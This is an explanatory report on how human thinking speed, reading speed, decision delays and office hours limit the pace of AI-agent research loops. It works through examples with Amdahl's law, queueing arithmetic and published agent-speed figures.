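# How human thinking speed and decision delays limit AI-accelerated research

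## What is a research loop, and where do people stand in it?

AI research advances mostly by experiment. Researchers have an idea for improving a model, the trained program at the core of a system such as ChatGPT or Claude. They write code to test the idea, run it on specialised chips, read the result and choose what to try next. This cycle is called the research loop.

Since 2025, AI companies have given a growing part of the research loop to agents, AI systems that use tools over many steps to finish a task. An agent can write a program, start an experiment and summarise the outcome at any hour, often in a fraction of the time a person needs. People still choose the direction, check results and approve large steps, and they read slowly, sleep and take time to reply. This leads to an argument that people will limit the future pace of AI, because the loop cannot run faster than they respond,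 however fast agents become. The strength of this argument depends on where people stand in the loop and how long work stops to wait for them.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher at an AI company decides at 10:00 on Monday to test a change in how a model learns, which she thinks will give the same skill with less computing. She spends half an hour making that choice and writing a page of instructions for an agent. By 11:30 the agent has written and tested the code. It then trains a small model twice, with and without the change, which takes six hours in total. At 17:30 it compares the two runs, and at 18:00 it sends her a summary.

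By then she has gone home. She opens the summary on Tuesday at 9:30, takes twenty minutes to judge whether the gain is real, and decides the idea deserves a trial on a large model. The trial would use chips that other teams want, so the head of her group must approve it. He is in meetings and doesn't read her request until 15:50. He thinks about it for ten minutes and says yes at 16:00.

A person had to act three times here: to choose the idea, to judge the result and to release the chips. Real loops often need a person at more points, because agents go wrong partway through. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use agents, reports that over the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

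The example took thirty hours of wall-clock time, which is elapsed time, including nights, weekends and waiting. The agent and chips worked for seven and a half of those hours, people worked for one, and the remaining twenty-one and a half were idle.

Decision latency is the time from when someone needs a human decision to when a person gives it. For the judgement on the small runs, it was 15 hours and 50 minutes, of which the researcher spent 20 minutes deciding. For the approval, it was 6 hours and 10 minutes, of which her boss spent 10 minutes deciding. The waiting had little to do with how hard the questions were. If the agent had finished an hour earlier, the researcher might well have answered before leaving, and the delay would not have included the night.

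Serial speed is how fast one thinker completes steps that must be done in order. Doubling the researcher's serial speed would save 25 minutes of the thirty hours. Throughput is how much work gets finished per day, however long each item takes. If she had started four agents on four ideas on Monday morning, she would have had four summaries on Tuesday instead of one, and her throughput would have risen almost fourfold. No single idea would have moved faster, and the last would have taken an hour longer because it had to wait while she read the other three.

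### Six phases, and who does them

Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a more general map of the loop in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). The paper borrows its method from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to track automation task by task. It splits the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, takes a test and its supporting code as input and produces final results. OpenAI adopted the scheme to sort the work its researchers give to agents, and the middle column below gives OpenAI's summary of the phases.

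| Phase | What it covers | Who does most of it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | People |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Shared: people set the goal, agents supply more and more of the method |
| Build | Code and datasets | Agents |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Moving towards agents, above all the watching and repair of runs |
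| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Shared: agents compute and summarise, people judge |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Shared: agents answer many technical questions, people pass on decisions |

The right-hand column is a rough reading of what the companies report about themselves. The evidence is clearest for "Build". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. By contrast, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set the research goals, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, stop or release a system. OpenAI's classification counts tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces, so it measures how much agents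 write in each phase, not how much of that phase's work they have taken over from people.

Tasks in the middle of the table are harder to classify because a single task can contain both kinds of work. Anthropic compares the range of work to stages of a career. A new employee is told that the export button is broken and fixes it. A more experienced employee is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says agents can now work out how to solve a vaguely stated problem, but lag well behind skilled people at choosing goals.

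A separate Anthropic study of coding sessions estimated this division. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Coding is only part of research, and the percentages depend on which decisions the classifier counted as meaningful.

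People can also do their part before the loop starts. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic calls this a miniature research loop, and it can run many times without a person because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The loop in the example had to stop because nobody had written down beforehand how large a gain on a small model would justify a large run. Often nobody can set that threshold in advance, because the result changes which questions are worth asking.

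### Hours of work, weeks of waiting

Peer review is a well-documented example of a short piece of work that involves a long wait. Before a journal accepts a paper, its editor asks experts in the field to read it and write reports. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) report that this process takes about 17 weeks and that each reviewer works about six hours per round.

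The studies behind both numbers support them, with some qualifications. Huisman and Smits (2017), in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, analysed 3,500 experiences that authors had reported to a website. Journals held the papers they eventually accepted for an average of seventeen weeks over about two rounds, not counting the time authors spent on revisions. Authors volunteered their reports, so the sample does not represent all journals. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, chose six hours as a cautious figure from surveys in which reviewers put their own time at 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. A later survey, *Scientific sinkhole*, found about four hours for a first review and two for a second, so six is, if anything, high.

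Two reviewers who each spend six hours on a paper in each of two rounds work 24 hours in total. Because they work in parallel, this takes only about twelve hours. Seventeen weeks contain 680 working hours at forty hours a week, so reading the paper and writing the reports takes up less than 2% of that time.

Huisman and Smits attribute the rest of the delay to reviewers and editors. Reviewers mostly work unpaid and anonymously, so they have little reason to put a review ahead of their other duties. Editors took 12 days on average to reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, though the abstract is often enough to make that decision. In one experiment that Huisman and Smits describe, a journal paid its reviewers, and the median time to a first response fell from 90 days to 70, presumably because reviewers started sooner rather than read faster. Their reports also grew longer.

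Peer review is an extreme case, because an AI company doesn't wait for a journal to review one experiment before starting the next, and a colleague usually answers within hours or days. But it shows that the length of a task can be a poor predictor of the delay around it.

### More people or faster people

Hiring can increase a company's research throughput without shortening the wait for each result. Suppose the firm in the example hires a second researcher with her own idea and her own agent. The firm now gets two results in thirty hours instead of one, but the first researcher's summary still goes unread until 9:30 on Tuesday because the person who has to judge it is asleep.

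Adding staff shortens a wait caused by a queue. If forty requests are waiting for one manager, a second manager who knows the projects well enough to judge them can take twenty. Hiring doesn't help when each step depends on the one before. If each experiment starts from the verdict on the last, ten loops of thirty hours take twelve and a half days, whether the company employs ten researchers or a thousand. Planners call the longest chain of dependent steps in a project its critical path, and its length is the shortest time the project can take.

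Reports of faster research often blur the distinction between speed and throughput. One case that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected is an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and finished 688 experiments in eight days. Each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand, which gives a speedup of roughly forty times. But if the 43 batches of 16 ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, so a chemist waiting for one particular result would have gained little. Hebenstreit and colleagues attribute speedups like this mainly to parallel and continuous operation, and they ask researchers to report speed and throughput separately.

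The same caution applies to the figures AI companies publish. OpenAI measures its agents' running time in eight-hour agent-workdays. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its supply of computing had grown too. These figures measure throughput and do not show how many days an idea takes to get from a researcher into a finished model. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind them.

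Throughput still matters a great deal if most progress comes from many small, independent improvements, and Anthropic argues that it largely does. In its account, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas that change the field arrive years apart. On that view, a researcher who steers ten times as much work speeds up the whole company even if she responds no faster. The disagreement is about how much of AI research can be done in parallel and how much has to wait for the previous answer.

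### Partial and full automation

A research loop is partially automated when AI does most of the tasks but people still do some that the loop cannot skip, and fully automated when no step needs a person. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5. At level 4, an AI system completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Only at level 5 does it work with little or no human involvement. A company could therefore raise all sixty-odd tasks to level 4 and still have a loop that stops every evening when its staff go home.

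Forecasters care about the gap between these stages because of a hypothesis called the software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates rapidly without more chips. The idea goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes a popular version in which people do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all of it, free of "slow human researchers". The post argues that this is too abrupt, because researchers already delegate some tasks, each generation of models takes over more of them, and the field could speed up greatly before any system can do the whole job. Epoch AI likewise notes that an explosion could "start"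 well before full automation, depending on the definition.

Human delay affects that prediction. If the agents and chips in the example did their share instantly but the waits for human decisions stayed the same, the loop would shrink from 30 hours to 22.5 and run a third faster. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a process cannot shorten it below the time the unchanged parts take. If instead the machines stayed the same and an AI system made the three human decisions instantly and equally well, the loop would take 7.5 hours and run four times as fast.

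The numbers are invented, and real waits would shift as results began to arrive during office hours. But the example shows why forecasters who agree about what agents can do may disagree about dates. If people remain on the critical path and answer slowly, partial automation speeds up research modestly, and a sharp acceleration follows once no human decision is required. If people answer within minutes, or agents can do useful work while they wait, much of the acceleration comes earlier and more gradually.

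## How fast do people think and decide, compared with AI agents?

Even a person who turns to an agent's question immediately has to read it, think and reply. These steps set a minimum for decision latency, however well a company arranges its working hours. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how fast people perform several of these steps, and AI companies publish speeds for their agents, but the two groups rarely use the same units.

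### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 10 bits can pick one possibility out of about a thousand. Meister explained the measure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, using the example of a typist, who could type on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

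An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the result, so striking a key harder adds nothing. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits a second by the same method.

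Finger speed might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister also examined tasks in which people take in information before they move. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, roughly 2^65, so a competitor who memorises one and then solves it blindfolded has absorbed about 65 bits. The table gives some of Zheng and Meister's figures.

| Activity | How much, in what time | Bits per second |
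|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Estimate from eye-movement research | 28–45 |
| Speaking | Estimate from 17 languages | 39 |

Ten bits a second is a round number for estimates that range from about 5 to 50, several of which are for world-record performances. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

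The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, which would raise the total enormously. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include reading a research result. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by his brain-implant company Paradromics, also describes a bottleneck below 50 bits a second, although the company would benefit if people had much more to transmit.

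Zheng and Meister apply their result to Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, which hopes to let people communicate with computers faster than their fingers allow. They predict that an implant would carry about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already carry. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious, because every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies on a fixed task. A faster internal stream of plans could exist, and its rate is an open question. Jiang still expects returns from faster implants to diminish, since a person must form, select and confirm each message.

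None of these rates predicts how long a research decision takes. The manager in the earlier example took ten minutes to give a yes-or-no answer, which is one bit. At 10 bits a second, he could have produced 6,000 bits in that time. He spent the time reading and weighing the request, but Zheng and Meister's measure counts only the outcome. Hick's law has the same limitation. *Artificial Stupidity* describes it as a linear relation between the time a choice takes and the information in the alternatives. In laboratory reaction tests, people manage about 5 bits a second, so choosing one of eight buttons (3 bits) takes roughly 0.6 seconds. Choosing one of eight research ideas also yields 3 bits, but the person first has to work out what each idea would lead to.

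### Reading, switching and losing sleep

Agents report mostly in text, so reading speed sets a more practical limit. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*. At 238 words a minute, a 1,000-word summary of an experiment takes just over four minutes to read.

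Training does not seem to raise reading speed much. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of research on reading, finds little evidence that anyone can read very fast and still understand well. Education Progress puts the laboratory ceiling at about 800 words a minute, which researchers reached by flashing words one at a time in the same spot so that readers did not have to move their eyes. The limit probably comes from how fast people understand language, since their silent reading rate is very close to the rate at which they listen most efficiently, according to the abstract of *A Lingering Question Addressed*. Reading time is only a lower bound on deciding time, because a person can understand every sentence of a report and still not know whether to believe it.

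Someone who supervises several agents also loses time switching between them. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, describes running five to twenty agents at once across the company he heads. He can keep up with about half a dozen on a good day. Beyond that, he forgets what an agent was doing and approves work he has not properly read.

Danjou connects this experience with older research. The psychologist Harold Pashler found that when people must choose responses to two tasks almost at once, the second choice waits for the first. These delays last a fraction of a second, and Danjou admits that he is stretching the experiments when he applies them to agents. Sophie Leroy used the term "attention residue" for the part of a person's attention that stays on the previous task. Gloria Mark found that people took more than twenty minutes to return fully to interrupted work. Much of that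 time went to other work rather than mental recovery, because people typically passed through two other tasks on the way back.

He also borrows a formula from research on people who control several drones. The number of agents one person can run equals the time each agent works usefully on its own, divided by the time the person spends on it each time it needs attention. In an invented example, if agents work alone for twenty minutes and each check takes four, one person can run five agents. If the person also needs six minutes at each switch to recall what the agent was doing, the number falls to two.

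People cannot make up the difference for long by staying awake. In an experiment published in 1999 by the sleep researchers Yvonne Harrison and James Horne, ten trained volunteers played a marketing game that required them to update their plans as new information came in. They played once after normal sleep and once after a night without any. After 32 to 36 hours awake, they kept repeating decisions that no longer worked and had trouble recognising that the situation had changed, although their scores on a test of critical reasoning did not fall. The sample was small, but the results suggest that an exhausted scientist might understand an agent's report well and still fail to change course in response.

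Milder sleep loss also adds up. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2003 that two weeks of six hours or less in bed each night produced deficits equivalent to up to two nights without sleep, and that participants were largely unaware of their decline. The tests covered alertness, working memory and mental arithmetic, so they are weaker evidence about judgement than Harrison and Horne's game. But the participants' unawareness suggests that a manager who gets up every night to answer agents would be a poor judge of whether the habit was doing harm.

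### How quickly agents work

A language model writes one token after another, so its speed in tokens per second is the closest counterpart to a person's typing or speaking speed. That speed depends on the model, the chips that run it and how many users share them. A hundred tokens a second is a convenient round figure for a large model, and some services are much faster.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. If every agent ran the whole time, a rough estimate of their speed on real research is 41 tokens a second each. This average includes any time the agents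 spent waiting for other programs, so the model probably wrote faster when it was generating text.

Output speed is a poor guide to how quickly an agent solves problems. A model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, and it produces a wrong answer as fast as a right one. Comparisons on finished tasks are more informative. The clearest is a test Anthropic runs on each new model, in which Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

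The 52-fold and fourfold speedups measure how much faster the code became, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much faster Claude thinks than a person. Anthropic gives the person's working time but not Claude's. Speedups also multiply, so a person who kept finding fourfold gains at the same rate would reach 52 times in a little under three rounds, or about 11 to 23 hours. The real figure would probably be higher, since people tend to find the easiest savings first, and some people might never get there. Anthropic warns against relying on the size of the multiple, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. It considers the comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. They show that Claude has overtaken skilled people at optimisation when the goal and the measure are fixed.

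Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the faulty setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster than a person. This is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish, and including failures would lower the average speedup. One Anthropic employee has a similar impression, that models implement, test and evaluate ideas about ten times faster than before.

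### Why one person cannot read one agent

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens a second is 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute. That is about 19 times Brysbaert's average reading speed. By Zheng and Meister's method for typing, it would be 375 bits a second, compared with 10 for an expert typist. At the slower 41 tokens a second, an agent still writes about 1,850 words a minute, nearly eight times as fast as a person reads. Even someone reading at the laboratory ceiling of 800 words a minute would fall behind. A normal reader would need a full eight-hour day to read what an agent writes in 25 minutes at 100 tokens a second.

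The gap is much larger when many agents run together. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes work would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Brysbaert's reading rate and a 2,000-hour working year give about 3,400 years, just below their range. To read everything as it appeared, OpenAI would have needed about 78,000 people reading nonstop for 88 hours.

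Like OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, these totals measure volume, and nobody needs to read all of it. Most of what an agent writes is intermediate reasoning, code that it later replaces, and messages to other agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe the Navier–Stokes result as machine-verified, meaning a program checked the steps of the proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem they cared about, but that takes far less reading. The conversion does show that a person can't follow an agent's work line by line as fast as the agent produces it, so anyone who wants the agent to run at full speed has to rely on summaries, samples or automatic checks.

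### The idea that speed alone matters

The argument that machines could transform research just by thinking faster predates today's AI agents. In 1965, I. J. Good made a prediction about machines that surpass people intellectually. A machine no smarter than a person might have a similar effect if it did the same thinking in much less time.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, is mainly about how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky objected to the common practice of extending the historical pace of improvement in computer chips into the future, because that pace came from researchers who all thought at human speed. He asked readers to imagine minds running a million times faster, for which a year of thinking would take about 31 seconds. He doubted that they would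 still need a year and a half of calendar time to design their next generation of chips.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example was a detailed simulation of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He distinguished this from systems that gain their power by combining many minds, and from systems that think better than people do. The first distinction resembles the one between serial speed and throughput.

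Today's agents meet only part of Bostrom's definition. They write quickly and finish some tasks about ten times faster than people, but they still lag behind skilled people at choosing goals. Zheng and Meister mention a narrower case in which speed alone would matter. In StarCraft, a fast strategy game, programs may compete against people only if their developers slow them to a rate of actions that people can sustain. Otherwise, quicker reactions would win even without better strategy. Whether speed matters this much in research depends on how often the next step is already clear and how often it needs an idea that more speed would not supply.

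### How much thinking is in a token?

Bostrom pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer processor runs through about two billion cycles in the same time, a ratio of ten million to one. In Anthropic's debugging example, the ratio is about ten to one. It is a million times smaller mainly because a brain has about 100 billion neurons working at once, so the speed of one neuron is a poor guide to the speed of the whole brain.

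Counting total computation avoids this mistake, but estimates for the brain are too uncertain for the comparison to help much. *Artificial Stupidity* cites two. One scales up from the computing that robots need to detect edges in images and gives about 10^14 instructions a second. The other, by Bostrom, starts from the number of synapses and gives at most about 10^17 operations a second. A large model that uses 500 billion of its parameters for each token would need about 10^12 operations per token, or 10^14 a second at 100 tokens a second. A second of human thought would then involve about as much computation as a second of the model's writing on the lower estimate, and up to a thousand times as much on the higher one.

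Jiang's analysis supports the view that a person's visible output understates the thinking behind it. A few words can convey a great deal because they select from the language, history and situation that the speaker and listener already share. When an experienced researcher says "try a smaller learning rate", her advice may rest on years of failed training runs. Dividing an agent's tokens per second by a person's words per minute treats her sentence as equal to any other of the same length.

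The objection has limits, because a model's token also draws on a large amount of stored knowledge and can depend on everything the agent has read during the task. Models also process input text in parallel, so an agent can read a long document much faster than it could write one, whereas a person reads at 238 words a minute. The objection therefore weakens claims that agents think thousands or millions of times faster than people, but it doesn't show that their speeds are close. Comparing how long people and agents take to finish the same task avoids having to define a thought. In the cases Anthropic describes, agents were around ten times faster, though those tasks had a clear way to tell when the work was done.

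## How much can a few human decisions slow a fast loop?

An agent that finishes a task ten times faster than a person does not make the research loop ten times faster, because the other parts of the loop take as long as before. Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when some proposed joining many processors into one machine. Amdahl's law, which came out of that debate, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster.

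### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967) disputed a popular view that large advances in computing required many computers working on a problem together. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were "housekeeping", such as moving data into place, which apparently had to be done in sequence. He thought a machine built for the purpose might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even if other processors did the rest of the job in no time, the whole job would run only five to seven times faster.

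Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the argument as a formula for a given number of processors. A more general version covers any process in which one part gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. As s grows, p / s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI tools for designing computer chips, gives an example. If writing a design takes 20% of a project and an AI tool writes 20 times faster, the whole project runs only 1.235 times as fast. A tool that wrote instantly would raise this to 1.25. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of real chip projects.

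### An eighty-hour cycle

Suppose one turn of a research loop takes 80 hours. Work that agents can do, such as writing code and analysing data, takes 60 hours. Experiments, whose length depends on the chips, take 12, and waiting for human decisions takes 8. These three parts don't overlap.

If agents do their part 50 times faster than people, the 60 hours shrink to 1.2. The cycle then takes 1.2 + 12 + 8 = 21.2 hours, which is 3.8 times faster than before. If agents worked infinitely fast, the cycle would take 20 hours, which is 4 times faster. If agents worked at 50 times human speed and nobody had to wait for a decision, it would take 13.2 hours, which is 6.1 times faster.

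| Speed of agents | Cycle with the human wait | Human share of the cycle | Cycle without the human wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 80 hours | 10% | 72 hours (1.1x) |
| 10 times faster | 26 hours (3.1x) | 31% | 18 hours (4.4x) |
| 50 times faster | 21.2 hours (3.8x) | 38% | 13.2 hours (6.1x) |
| Infinitely fast | 20 hours (4x) | 40% | 12 hours (6.7x) |

The 50-fold speedup is an assumption about future agents. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), an essay on how much faster AI companies would progress if AI did their research, also uses 50, but that includes a factor of three for working round the clock, so its agents would be about 17 times as fast as people while both were working. In the examples Anthropic has published, agents finished tasks around ten times faster than people. Increasing the speedup from 10 to 50 saves 4.8 hours per cycle, less than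 the 8 hours saved by removing the human wait at any agent speed.

How much a company gains by removing those 8 hours of waiting depends on what it has already automated. If it had removed the wait before it had any agents, the cycle would have gone from 80 hours to 72 and run 11% faster. With agents at 50 times human speed, removing the same 8 hours makes the cycle 61% faster. Pistillo and colleagues warn that each further step a company hands to AI speeds up its research more than the last one did, so companies have a growing incentive to take people out of the loop, especially if they fear their competitors.

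### Nights and weekends

The 8 hours in the example are a guess, but working hours alone give a rough idea of how long a real request might wait. Suppose an agent's request arrives at a random moment of the week and only one person can answer it. She works from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and answers at once whenever she is at work.

She is away for four weeknights of 16 hours each and for a weekend of 64 hours, from 17:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday. A week has 168 hours, so the chance that the request arrives during a gap of g hours is g / 168. It is equally likely to arrive at any point in the gap, so it waits g / 2 hours on average. Multiplying the two gives g² / (2 × 168) for each gap, and adding up the gaps gives the mean wait:

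(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) = 5,120 / 336 = 15.2 hours

In about 15.2 hours, an agent working at 50 times human speed could do about 760 hours of human work, or 19 forty-hour weeks. At ten times human speed, it could do about 150 hours.

Waits vary widely around the mean. About 24% of requests arrive while she is at work and don't wait at all, and half of all requests get an answer within 8.8 hours. Only 38% of requests arrive over the weekend, but they account for 80% of the average wait because the formula squares the length of each gap.

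The same rule applies to bus passengers. The University of Chicago's *STAT253/317 Winter 2019 Lecture 18* (2019) explains that someone who turns up at a random time waits five minutes on average if buses come exactly every ten minutes. If the intervals vary around the same average, the wait gets longer, because more people arrive during the long intervals than during the short ones. With equal numbers of 5- and 15-minute intervals, the average wait is 6.25 minutes. *Paradoxes and Counter-Intuitive Examples in Analysis of Queues* gives the mean wait as (σ² + τ²) / 2τ, where τ is the mean interval and σ² is its variance. Messages wait in the same way for a person who reads them only at set times. If she reads them once each weekday at 9:00, the intervals are four of 24 hours and one of 72, and the mean wait is 22.3 hours. Five evenly spaced readings a week would reduce it to 16.8 hours.

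Other habits give very different waits:

| When the person answers | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| Weekdays at 9:00 only | 22.3 hours |
| Weekdays 9:00–17:00, after two working hours | 18.8 hours |
| Weekdays 9:00–17:00, at once | 15.2 hours |
| Every day 9:00–17:00, at once | 5.3 hours |
| Every day 7:00–23:00, at once | 1.3 hours |

A two-hour delay in the office adds 3.5 hours to the average, because a request that arrives after 15:00 slips to the next working day.

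The assumption that requests arrive at random is the weakest one. It suits an agent whose tasks last many days and could end at any time. In a fast loop, each request follows the last decision by a fixed interval, and people make decisions during office hours. In the example with agents at 50 times human speed, the agents and experiments need 13.2 hours between decisions. If the researcher decides at 9:00 on Monday, the next result arrives at 22:12 and waits until 9:00 on Tuesday. Friday's result waits until Monday. The loop therefore turns once per working day, or five times a week, at an average of 33.6 hours per turn. Without the person, it would turn 12.7 times a week.

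Faster agents alone would not speed up this loop. Even if they worked instantly, the result would arrive at 21:00 and wait until morning. The loop would speed up only if agents and experiments together took no more than eight hours. She would then have a result by 17:00 and could start another turn before going home, making ten turns a week.

In a loop with very short steps, such as one where an agent needs an answer every five minutes, nearly all requests arrive while the researcher is at her desk, so the average wait per request is short. But the loop stops for the 128 hours a week when she is away, so it would run 168 / 40 = 4.2 times as fast if it didn't need her answers. Office hours alone can't slow any loop by more than this factor, whatever the length of its steps, provided the person answers at once. If she takes time to answer, the slowdown has no such limit. At two working hours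 per answer, a single chain of decisions gets at most 20 answers a week, however fast the agents and chips become.

### Other work in the meantime

This waiting doesn't matter if the agents can do something equally useful in the meantime. The hardware usually allows this. An agent's session is the running record of one task, which the model needs to continue. To avoid reprocessing the whole record at each step, the server keeps a saved state, called the KV cache, in the fast memory attached to the chip. A session that is waiting for a person needs this memory but no computation, so the chip can work on other sessions.

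*Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) measures the serving capacity that a company gives up to keep or restore an agent's saved state when the agent pauses for a person to approve an action. The operator can keep the state on the chip, move it to slower memory, or delete it and rebuild it when the person replies. Approvals can take anywhere from minutes to hours, and no single time limit for keeping the state suits every kind of approval.

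Production records show the same problem. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers a day of traffic from three applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, and finds that sessions spent far longer idle with their state saved than working. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), most pauses within a session lasted around ten seconds or less, but the longest lasted 7.9 days. A short time limit on saved state discards what returning sessions need, while a long one fills the memory with sessions that nobody will resume for hours. Engineers can manage both problems, which waste much less than leaving the chip unused would. Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people therefore does not mean that 80% of its chips are idle.

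Gustafson made a related objection to Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, his team ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula allows speedups of about 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. He explained that people use a bigger machine to solve a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, in the same time, rather than to solve the same problem sooner. The sequential part takes as long as before, so it becomes a much smaller share of the work.

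A company with fast agents can also work on several ideas at once. An agent works for only 1.2 hours of the 21.2-hour cycle, so it could prepare 17 ideas in the time one idea takes to complete the cycle. The company would need chips to run all 17 experiments and people to judge them, and those people may then have a backlog.

Researchers disagree about how much 17 parallel ideas are worth compared with one idea that moves faster. In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, one participant applies about the harshest discount he has heard of, raising the amount of parallel work to the power of 0.4. At that rate, 50 times as many workers are worth only about five times the speed, and 17 parallel ideas are worth about three times the speed of one. Removing the human wait makes the cycle only 1.6 times as fast. A company might be able to do both, but the comparison shows why a lab with plenty of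 independent ideas might not be slowed much by its researchers' delays.

### When each decision depends on the last

Extra parallel work doesn't help when each step needs the previous answer, as in the ten thirty-hour loops described earlier, so even the harsh discount of 0.4 overstates its value there. The company could look for ten independent findings at once and have them in one 21.2-hour cycle. But ten findings take 212 hours if each experiment depends on what a person concluded from the one before. People account for 80 of those hours, which lie on the critical path, so running seventeen other projects in the meantime doesn't shorten them.

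*Dependent steps also limit teams of AI agents.* *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports tests in which teams of agents of different sizes worked on the same tasks. Larger teams finished faster when the parts of a task were independent, but adding agents gained almost nothing when nearly every part depended on an earlier one. Even on the most parallel tasks, the speedup was well below what Amdahl's law allows, presumably because agents also have to coordinate. These teams never waited for people, so the tests don't measure how long a research decision takes. They do show that adding agents helps little when most of the work is waiting for an answer.

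Much of the dispute about AI-accelerated research therefore comes down to how often its steps depend on each other. One participant in the *Slow corporations* discussion says both sides picture the research as a tree of steps. Some people see a deep, narrow tree, where one slow step holds up everything after it. Others see a wide tree, where a company that can pay for the computing can get around any slow step. He complains that both sides rely on intuition and suggests building simple models of such trees instead.

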